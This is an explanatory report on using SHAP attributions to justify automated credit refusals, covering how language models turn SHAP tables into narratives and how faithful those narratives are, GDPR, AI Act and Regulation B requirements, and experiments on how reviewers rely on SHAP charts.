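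Software should therefore check the applicant's value against the comparison group before it picks a phrase. If no true phrase makes sense as a reason, someone needs to look at the model.

The SHAP value for a group of features doesn't show which feature to name in the written reason. A large value for revolving credit could reflect a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. The applicant's balance was about twice the average for similar applicants, while her limit was about the same, which points to heavy use. The lender can then write "you are using 53% of your credit limit" instead of "revolving credit", and the applicant can check that figure.

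Some features are hard to put into plain words. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's "character" was too low. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, then built models from the five most understandable of the ten most predictive features. They report that accuracy stayed high, though they had not yet tested the resulting explanations on users.

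### Text from templates and language models

The simplest way to write the text is to have a program insert names and values into prepared sentences. Chromik, in *Making SHAP Rap*, did this for a fictional lending platform and tested it with 16 people. Several liked the simple language, but one also wanted a summary of each loan request. Templates produce separate statements, which language models can join into a connected account.

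In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP, the prediction and a table of feature values and SHAP values. They asked it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences. More than 90% of the lay people they surveyed found the stories convincing. In a credit-scoring test, people answered comprehension questions correctly more often with a story than with SHAP values alone.

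These surveys don't show whether a text matches the SHAP values, because a false story can also be convincing. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with two components. One prompts GPT-4o to write a narrative from each feature's name, value and SHAP value. The other uses GPT-4o to grade the narrative for accuracy, completeness and style, so that software can show the ordinary chart if the grade is too low.

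The grader agreed with human accuracy labels on 48 of 50 test narratives and missed one of the 16 faulty ones. It did worse on new material. It gave every narrative in one malware dataset zero for accuracy, possibly because the narratives used words such as "larger" and the grader had no information about typical file sizes. Adding three or five handwritten examples to the prompt improved the narratives' style, but the average accuracy grade fell from 100% to 78%. Grading errors may explain some of that drop.

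### Scoring faithfulness

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) replaces the overall grade with three narrower checks. A second language model reads the narrative and lists each feature's rank, direction and value, and an ordinary program compares the list with the SHAP table. In tests, this method caught all 60 narratives written from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones.

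Suppose a narrative about the loan applicant correctly reports that debt and the late payment both raised her risk, but wrongly puts debt first. Its direction and value scores are 100%, while its rank score is zero because swapping the two features puts both in the wrong place.

The four models the research team tested got 96% to more than 99% of directions right, about as many as the team did in its own writing. But when the team reversed the signs in the table, so that scoring goals appeared to hurt a football team's chances of an award, the models changed 15–31% of the signs back. They tended to write what seemed reasonable even when the table contradicted it. This is a serious problem for a lender, because an explanation is most useful when the lender's model has done something unexpected.

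None of the three checks detects invented causes. A narrative may correctly report that short employment raised a score and then add that the applicant's income must be unstable, which nobody has established. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked the language model writing the narratives for such suggestions, and tried to detect unreasonable ones by measuring how improbable they were according to another language model. This worked on most sentences they had altered by hand, but not reliably on whole narratives written from reversed tables.

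Another measure is how much of the explanation a text covers. The clinical narratives in *NEURON* (2026) covered 94% of the total absolute SHAP value. High coverage shows that the text mentions the important features, but a separate check is needed to confirm that it correctly says whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

### Error rates in newer studies

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models on 100 adverse decisions from each of four datasets, covering credit, employment and education. The prompt contained the person's profile, typical values among accepted people, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows the percentage of correct statements.

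| Language model | All four datasets: value | Direction | Order | German Credit: value | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 100 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 90.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 96.1 | 60.5 | 74.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 91.7 | 67.8 | 70.3 |

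These percentages are calculated per feature, so with three features per letter, 98% accuracy on direction means about six wrong directions in every 100 letters.

In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. In the German Credit data, for example, having no checking account sounds like a bad sign, but it lowered the predicted risk. GPT-4o mini never described this or two similar features correctly. Other errors were invented claims, such as that some students had "faced challenges in the past" when they had never failed a class.

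Those inventions often occurred when all three top features were favourable. This combination was possible because the study assigned students to remedial classes at a predicted failure risk of only 10%, so a student's risk could be below SHAP's base value and still above the threshold. Comparing the person with accepted people avoids this, because the attributions must then add up to a difference in the adverse direction, which requires at least one adverse feature. If the lender also passes only the adverse reasons to the language model, it removes the main opportunity for these errors.

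In the employment data, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. The gap arose because it almost always misdescribed one to five years of work experience, which was favourable and more common among women. Hiding people's sex from the language model didn't solve this kind of problem, because the feature values caused it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant group differences in faithfulness.

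Checking and revising the text can remove many errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tested this on 100 narratives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the claims from each narrative, a program compared them with the SHAP table, and Claude rewrote the narratives in which the program found errors. The number of narratives with detected errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Adding a component that suggested improvements to the flow of the text made the order of the features less accurate on four of the five datasets. The study did not check for errors that the extraction step had missed, so more than three narratives may still have contained errors.

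For a letter with one to four reasons, a template is usually better than a language model. A program can insert the correct values and directions every time, and the applicant loses little by reading separate sentences. If a lender uses a language model, the program should still choose and order the reasons, and a person should check the text for invented causes.

### A faulty and a corrected statement

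A language model that received the applicant's whole form might produce this:

> We declined your application mainly because of your high debt. Your short time in employment also suggests that your income is unstable. A late payment on your file was a smaller factor. If you reduce your debt, you should qualify for a loan.

All three facts about the applicant match her form, so a check of the values would find no error. But the statement ranks debt above the late payment, cites short employment, which has no effect on the model's score, and wrongly treats her income as a problem. The advice is also wrong, because she would still score 20 with low debt.

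A corrected statement would be:

> We declined your application because your credit file shows a late payment. Our model gave your application 50 risk points, and we decline applications with 20 or more. Without the late payment, you would have scored 15 and we would have approved the loan. Your high debt also raised your score, but reducing it would not have changed our decision. If the late payment is not yours, please tell us and we will score your application again.

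A real letter should also give the date of the late payment and the name of the creditor, so she can check whether the payment was hers.

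## What the law requires a justification to contain

The corrected letter tells the refused applicant about the late payment, her scores with and without it, and the effect of her debt. Whether that is legally enough depends on where she lives. The European and American rules don't mention SHAP, and they differ in who has to explain what to whom.

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What the explanation must cover | Would a list of SHAP values be enough? |
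|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation behind an automated decision, to the person who asks | How it actually used her data to reach the result | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system, to the person who asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's developer, to the reviewer, through the design | What the reviewer needs to interpret and override the output | It can be one of several tools |
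| US Regulation B | The lender, to the refused applicant | The specific principal reasons | Only once the lender has turned it into accurate reasons |

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

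A person can't effectively contest an automated decision without knowing how the organisation reached it. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR therefore lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide this kind of information without waiting for a request.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not, because the right appears only in recital 71, which is introductory text without binding force. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that the right exists, in the second of two judgments on credit scoring.

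The earlier judgment, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA claimed to have decided nothing.

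The lender in the running example has its own model, and a reviewer makes the final decision. The refusal may still fall under Article 22. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and the person has the authority and competence to change the result. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation within seconds probably doesn't meet that standard.

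### A refusal over €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a mobile operator that refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a woman identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain its logic to CK. The company challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret protected anything it hadn't already told her. It had told her only a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this was not enough. The company provided nothing further, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company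 had complied. CK then took the city to court.

The information the company had sent CK, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the explanation was false. It asked the Court of Justice what information would count as meaningful, and whether CK had to be able to check it.

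The Vienna court had also appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what the company should disclose:

- the personal data it had processed about CK
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

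The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula alone doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step. An organisation must explain its system even when the system is complex.

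The judgment then suggests that, for profiling of this kind, the national court could find an explanation adequate if it tells CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

### Attributions and the effect of different data

The Vienna court had asked whether CK should learn how each input influenced her rating, which is close to asking for SHAP values. The Court of Justice neither required this nor ruled it out. Its own example was an explanation of how different data would have changed the result, which corresponds to re-scoring.

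Subtracting the loan applicant's SHAP values from her score suggests that neither change alone would get her the loan, but re-scoring shows that removing the late payment would. A list of SHAP values therefore can't replace the information that the Court described.

A lender could still argue that the list is adequate, since the judgment says only that a court "could" accept an explanation of how different data would have changed the result. But the person must at least be able to understand which of her data the organisation used, and SHAP values don't reliably show this. Conditional SHAP can assign a nonzero value to short employment, which the model never uses, and interventional SHAP can assign zero to the late payment, which the model does use. The lender should therefore list the model's inputs separately. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), isn't binding,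 but it adds to that part of the judgment that the person must understand how the organisation used the data.

The explanation must also describe the procedure "actually applied". If the Vienna court establishes that the real assessment differed from the result sent to CK, the company has to explain the difference. A lender could also describe a procedure it did not apply to the applicant, without meaning to mislead her. This could happen if it explains a newer version of the model than the one that scored her, or uses a second model that predicts the attributions and sometimes gets the main reason wrong.

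An accurate account of the procedure doesn't show whether the data were correct. If the late payment was another customer's, SHAP will correctly attribute points to a false entry. The Court of Justice of the European Union based the right to check for such mistakes on the opening words of Article 15(1), which give people access to their personal data. The applicant needs the explanation to identify the late payment and the data to check whose it was.

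Trade secrets can limit what she receives, but the lender can't settle the matter by invoking one. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in that case. The judgment rejects an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. SHAP values reveal so little about the model that they might seem a convenient compromise, but this also makes them weak evidence that the lender has described the model correctly. An authority with access to the model could re-score the application instead.

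The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, but these were still being negotiated when the AI Act changes took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR leaves a gap when a person really makes the decision and the model only advises. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these cases. It applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, whether or not a human was involved. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The amended text, on the European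 Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, limits this right to cases in which other EU law doesn't already provide it.

Article 86 covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. The list includes credit assessment, except for systems that detect financial fraud. Models that are high-risk only because they are part of a medical device come under a different annex. Article 86 therefore protects a refused borrower more than it protects most people whose payments a fraud model blocked or whose risk a clinical model estimated.

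A SHAP list covers only part of what Article 86 requires. It doesn't describe the system's role, such as whether the model issued a recommendation, whether anyone checked it and whether that person could have decided otherwise. It also omits the cutoff, which is surely a main element of a decision to refuse everyone who scores 20 or more. And if the reviewer refused the loan for a reason outside the model, the main element won't have a SHAP value.

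The lender's corrected letter is better because it gives the score, the cutoff and the entry that made the difference. However, "we declined your application" does not make clear who or what made the decision. The lender could fix this by adding, provided it is true, "Our model recommended refusal, and a member of staff reviewed your file and agreed."

The law is less clear about who owes the explanation when one company runs the model and another takes the decision, as in CK's case. Article 86 places the duty on a deployer that both uses the system and takes the decision. A phone company that only buys a score could deny that it uses the system.

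### When each article applies

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act, though not every rule on high-risk systems, contrary to the impression many summaries give. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover classification, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of the companies that develop and use them. For systems in Annex III, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027.

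| Provision | Place in the Act | Date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86, explanation | Chapter IX | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 12, ability to keep logs | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 19 and 26, storing logs and organising oversight | Chapter III, Section 3 | 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 has no start date of its own, so it follows the general rule that the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless the Act itself provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*).

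Not every refused borrower can rely on Article 86 yet, because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. Article 111(2) also exempts operators of systems already in service before the high-risk rules apply, unless the design of those systems changes significantly from that date onwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

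The transitional rule, read literally, covers every private lender's credit model in use today. A lender could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027, and perhaps not afterwards if it leaves its model unchanged. An applicant could reply that the legislature chose to postpone other parts of the law but not this article. The lender's argument seems stronger on the wording, but the article has applied for only about two months, and courts have had little time to consider it. A lender designing its letters now would be unwise to rely on the exemption, since any major redesign of the model after the deadline would end it.

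### Human oversight and logs

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It concerns the reviewer, and the applicant can't use it to demand an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* places effective oversight among the requirements for the system itself. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly using the available interpretation tools, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

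A waterfall chart is an interpretation tool, but supplying one doesn't show that the reviewer will interpret the output correctly, and it doesn't give the reviewer the authority to disagree with that output. A screen that also re-scores the application after a correction and warns about unusual cases would meet the duty better. Experiments would have to test whether SHAP charts make reviewers more or less prone to automation bias.

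Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it worked and notice risks. Developers and users must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Banks keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

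None of these articles expressly requires anyone to store SHAP values or the reasons for a human decision. A lender could therefore keep all the required logs and still be unable to tell an applicant who asks a year later why it refused her. American lenders must keep more of the relevant material. Regulation B generally requires them to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying her of the decision.

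### Principal reasons under Regulation B

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the American law against discrimination in lending. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. A consumer who is refused is entitled to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. According to the text on BankersOnline, telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

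The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. The lender must disclose a true reason, such as the commentary's example of "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how it relates to her credit.

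In other respects the standard is low. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying it was too short. It doesn't have to give her score, the cutoff or the size of each contribution. She couldn't use the numbers in a bare list of SHAP values anyway. A letter with the words "late payment" might be sufficient.

Choosing the factors is the hard part. Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may use either of the scorecard comparisons already described, comparing the applicant with the average for applicants who only just passed or with the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

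Neither method covers the 20 points that the lender's formula adds only when high debt and a late payment occur together. SHAP can divide these points between the two factors while keeping the commentary's comparison groups. Among the lender's last 100 applicants, those who only just passed had high debt but none of the formula's other factors.

| Comparison group | Late payment | High debt | Short employment |
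|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 applicants | 28.5 | 6 | 0 |

The late payment comes first in both comparisons, but only the second gives a reason to mention debt. It is hard to say whether SHAP calculations like these are "substantially similar" to the official methods, because without separate scores for each factor there is no official answer to compare them with. The best a lender can do is show that SHAP reproduces the traditional reasons on a scorecard, then use the same comparison group for the complex model.

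Conditional SHAP is a much riskier choice here because it can attribute a decision to a factor that the system did not score, if that factor is correlated with one it did. The stated reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored. A letter would break that rule if it cited short employment, which the system did not score, because short employment tends to accompany late payments.

American law also seems to let a lender give a reason without the context that European law would add. Both official methods select reasons by the points an applicant lost, without testing whether removing a factor would have changed the decision. A lender that compares an applicant with all applicants could therefore list debt as the second reason without telling her that paying it off wouldn't get her the loan. She could have learned this from information about how different data would have affected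 the decision.

### Reasons from the model and from the reviewer

SHAP values are the wrong source of reasons for a refusal that the model didn't cause. The CFPB commentary covers decisions that combine a score with human judgment. If the applicant failed the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the factors scored. If she passed it and a reviewer then refused her, the reasons must come from what the reviewer considered, even if the model had scored some of the same factors. If her score fell in a grey band between approval and refusal and a reviewer then refused her, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the review.

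An applicant whose only mark is high debt scores 15 and passes, but the reviewer refuses her because her income documents don't match. SHAP would assign 10 points to her debt compared with someone with no marks, and a letter generated automatically from that result would falsely give debt as the reason for refusal. Before the lender can choose a reason, it has to know whether the refusal came from the score or the reviewer, and a record of the final outcome alone won't show that.

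Another rule says that if a method automatically refuses everyone with a certain factor, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that specific factor. The lender's formula has no explicit rule of this kind, but every applicant with a late payment scores at least 20 and is refused. It would be strange if the lender could make the late payment less prominent just because the automatic refusal results from the scoring and not from an explicit rule.

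Many lenders also use a score from a credit bureau. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires them to disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. Those factors explain the bureau's score, and disclosing them doesn't satisfy Regulation B. A refusal letter may therefore contain two different lists of reasons that are both correct.

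### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars, both withdrawn on 12 May 2025, that articles about SHAP in lending often cite as current guidance. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders had to give specific reasons even when they used complex algorithms that they couldn't fully understand. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using such models could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons were inaccurate or too vague.

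Withdrawing the circulars didn't change the regulation. Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, and the rules make no exception for complex models. An appendix to Regulation B, available on CustomsMobile, still contains the main point of the 2023 circular, which is that ticking the closest reason on the form isn't enough if the form doesn't list the factor the lender used.

The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes to the rules on indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. It lists no change to the duty to give reasons. But lenders have lost an official reading of how that duty applies to complex models, and applicants can no longer cite it.

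### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

SHAP is a post-hoc method, which explains a model's output after the model has produced it. The case for its use in law is strongest in American lending. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* presents Shapley values as a way to find reasons for refusals by complex models, and Sudjianto and Burakov build on the official method of comparing a refused applicant with those who narrowly passed. Regulation B does not require a particular method, and for an additive scorecard SHAP gives the same points as the traditional calculation. A defender can also point out that no law discussed here requires a justification to contain the whole model. The Court of Justice held that a complex formula would not be a proper explanation, so every lender has to simplify somehow.

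In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argue that an organisation and the person it has refused usually have opposing interests. The organisation also chooses the explanation method and its settings, and a complex model has no single correct explanation that would expose a self-serving choice. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for the law's transparency aims, which other mechanisms can often serve better.

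The loan example supports their premise, since the lender could keep the late payment out of its explanation by choosing a different reference applicant. Fixing the comparison group in advance prevents the lender from choosing a new excuse for each applicant, but it could still choose a group that keeps an embarrassing factor out of all its letters. Someone outside the company has to be able to examine that choice.

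The bureau took a position between these two in its 2022 circular. It warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible with models that are hard to interpret. The circular is no longer in effect, but a lender accused of giving a false reason would still need evidence that the reason was true.

Even with evidence that the SHAP values are free of sampling error, the lender would have to re-score the application to show that the stated reason made a difference, because exact SHAP values are still averages.

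Some critics would therefore replace attributions with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in 2017, partly because they don't require the organisation to disclose the model. The Court of Justice's example is very similar to a counterfactual explanation.

Counterfactuals also let a lender choose which reasons to disclose. If a lender refuses only people with both high debt and a late payment, removing either would lead to approval. The lender could therefore mention the debt and omit a late payment that it knows to be doubtful. But each counterfactual specifies the result the application would have received with a particular entry changed, and a regulator with access to the model can test that claim in a single run.

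## How reviewers behave when shown SHAP values

The EU's rules on human oversight protect an applicant only if the reviewer notices when the model is wrong and overrules it. In the loan example, the reviewer sees a score of 50, a recommendation to refuse, and a waterfall chart with 25 points for the late payment and 20 for high debt. If the late payment belongs to another customer, the reviewer should approve the loan. Lenders show the chart partly because they hope it helps reviewers catch such mistakes.

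Experiments on showing reviewers SHAP values often seem to disagree, partly because they measure different things: whether reviewers like the chart, trust the model more because of it, understand what it means, or make better decisions with it. Any of these can happen without the others.

### Measures of reliance

Suppose a reviewer assesses 100 cases, and the model's recommendation is right in 80 and wrong in 20. Each case has only two possible decisions, so an override corrects a wrong recommendation but turns a right one into an error.

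| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
| Reviewer A | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 72 + 12 = 84 |
| Reviewer B | 6 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 78 + 6 = 84 |
| Overrides one case in five at random | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 64 + 4 = 68 |

If SHAP charts made Reviewer A behave like Reviewer B, the reviewer would make half as many useful overrides. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses would have a 30% chance of getting the loan, down from 60%. Accuracy would stay at 84%, so a study that measured only accuracy would find no effect.

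Reviewer B accepts 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations, which is over-reliance. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is overriding a correct recommendation, and Reviewer A does this more often. A lender has to know both rates, because the number of overrides alone doesn't distinguish Reviewer A from the random reviewer, who also overrides 20 cases.

Calculating either rate also requires knowing the right answer. Lenders often don't know it, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Experiments therefore use past cases with known outcomes, or invented cases on which experts have agreed.

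When people estimate a number instead of choosing yes or no, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{advice}}$$

The weight of advice measures how far advice moves a reviewer's estimate, whether or not the advice is good. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. If a reviewer first puts the risk of default at 10%, sees the model's estimate of 30% and settles on 20%, the weight of advice is 0.5.

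Many studies also ask people how confident they are. Higher confidence is welcome if accuracy rises too. If accuracy stays the same, higher confidence is a reason to check for over-reliance, but it doesn't show how often people accepted wrong advice.

### Eight versions of SHAP in risk reviews

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran the most direct test of SHAP in this kind of work, recording 3,735 case reviews by 37 people. Participants judged whether each case was a risk, using data on maternal health, German loans, income, home-equity credit and card payments from a real fraud system. The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, short reasons generated from them, and the case's feature values.

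The attributions came from one of eight versions of SHAP, assigned at random, and some reviews had no explanation. The researchers kept the layout identical and didn't tell participants which version they were seeing. Their statistical model allowed for differences between participants, between datasets and in case difficulty.

| Version of SHAP | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Explanation rated clear |
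|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, all zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Fixed reference, average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform draws from each feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Interventional | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Interventional, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Outcome-restricted | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

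The numbers are odds ratios, so 1 means no difference. The first two columns compare each version against no explanation, and the last compares it against the average rating.

None of the SHAP versions reliably improved accuracy, but conditional SHAP, counterfactual SHAP and the fixed reference with average values clearly raised confidence. For conditional SHAP, the odds ratio of 1.58 means that if people felt strongly confident in 30% of reviews without an explanation, the share would be about 40% with one.

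The 95% interval for conditional SHAP's effect on accuracy runs from an odds ratio of about 0.68 to 1.44. If people got 80% of cases right without an explanation, that range corresponds to getting between 73% and 85% right with one. The study therefore gives no evidence that conditional SHAP helps, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations encourage over-reliance. They infer this from higher confidence without higher accuracy, but do not report how often people accepted wrong outputs with and without an explanation. In the 100-case example, this would mean reporting the final column but not the two override rates. Their results are consistent with a shift from Reviewer A to Reviewer B, but also with no change in overrides.

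The researchers also found that the odds of a correct decision fell by 81% for each unit increase in their measure of the model's error on a case. People thus tended to be wrong where the model was wrong. They may have followed the score, but some cases mislead people and models alike. The figure also covers all the conditions together, so it can't show that SHAP made the problem worse. The researchers have released their case-level measurements, so someone else may be able to calculate the missing rates.

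Five of the seven authors are affiliated with Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and supplied the card-payment data. This is a smaller concern than the choice of participants, because the results don't obviously favor a company that provides explanations to its customers. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and on every dataset most participants said they lacked knowledge of the field. Someone who knows little about maternal health has few grounds for disagreeing with a model of it, whatever chart they are shown. The professionals were no more accurate than the others, though.

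Participants found outcome-restricted SHAP more confusing than most versions, and they may have needed to know what the comparison was. This is awkward for lenders, because outcome-restricted SHAP can compare a refused applicant with approved ones, which suits a refusal. The clarity ratings also didn't follow the usual technical measures of quality. Explanations that concentrated on a few features went with lower confidence in this study, although designers often assume that people prefer them.

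### The earlier fraud experiments

Sérgio Jesus and colleagues at Feedzai had obtained a more favourable result five years earlier, in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). They gave fraud analysts transactions to review in three stages. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation from SHAP or one of two other methods.

The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding the model's score lowered their accuracy, and adding the explanation recovered only part of the loss. Without the data-only stage, the explanations would have appeared simply to improve accuracy.

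In 2024, Kasun Amarasinghe and colleagues, including Jesus, improved the experiment's design to make it closer to real fraud work. This time they found no evidence that the explanations were useful. The accuracy results of Oliveira e Silva and colleagues are consistent with the better designed of these two earlier experiments.

### Explanations that increase acceptance

Explanations sometimes change what people decide. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) studied 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before surgery. They made decisions about patients described to them, saw a system's advice, and then decided again. The advice came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and an interpretation in clinical terms. Each form had six cases, and the researchers balanced the order.

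Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical interpretation. The average weight of advice varied between groups:

| Clinicians | Advice only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

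The differences were statistically significant for faculty, residents and emergency departments, but not for fellows or surgical departments. These tests compare all three forms at once, so they don't show whether SHAP alone made a difference within a group.

The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether the final order was right for the patient, so greater acceptance doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Suppose a senior doctor plans to order 2 units of blood and the system recommends 6. With the faculty's average weights of advice, the final order would be about 3.4 units with advice only, 4.3 with SHAP and 4.9 with the clinical interpretation. Each explanation improves the order if the patient needs 6 units and makes it worse if the patient needs 2, but the weight of advice is the same in both cases.

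Trust and satisfaction were correlated with acceptance, but the satisfaction result partly reflects how the study measured it. Clinicians who received only a result, with no explanation, still rated their satisfaction with the explanation, so their low scores were to be expected.

A triage experiment in Vienna found no such increase in acceptance (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023, *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*). Thirty-two physicians estimated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients before and after seeing advice. They believed the advice came from two AI systems, one of which gave explanations, but both gave the same predetermined number for each patient. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

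The explanation was a chart of influential factors with randomly generated values, not a SHAP explanation. At least seven months later, the researchers asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave the system with explanations a median of 7 out of 10 and the other system a median of 4. The uninformative chart had apparently made the system seem more trustworthy without making physicians follow its advice more closely.

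In 30% of evaluations the physicians didn't change their estimate, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway towards the advice. Some had questioned the factors in the chart, and Laxar and colleagues think this may have made them more sceptical. Time pressure may also have mattered, since the physicians had four hours for all 59 patients.

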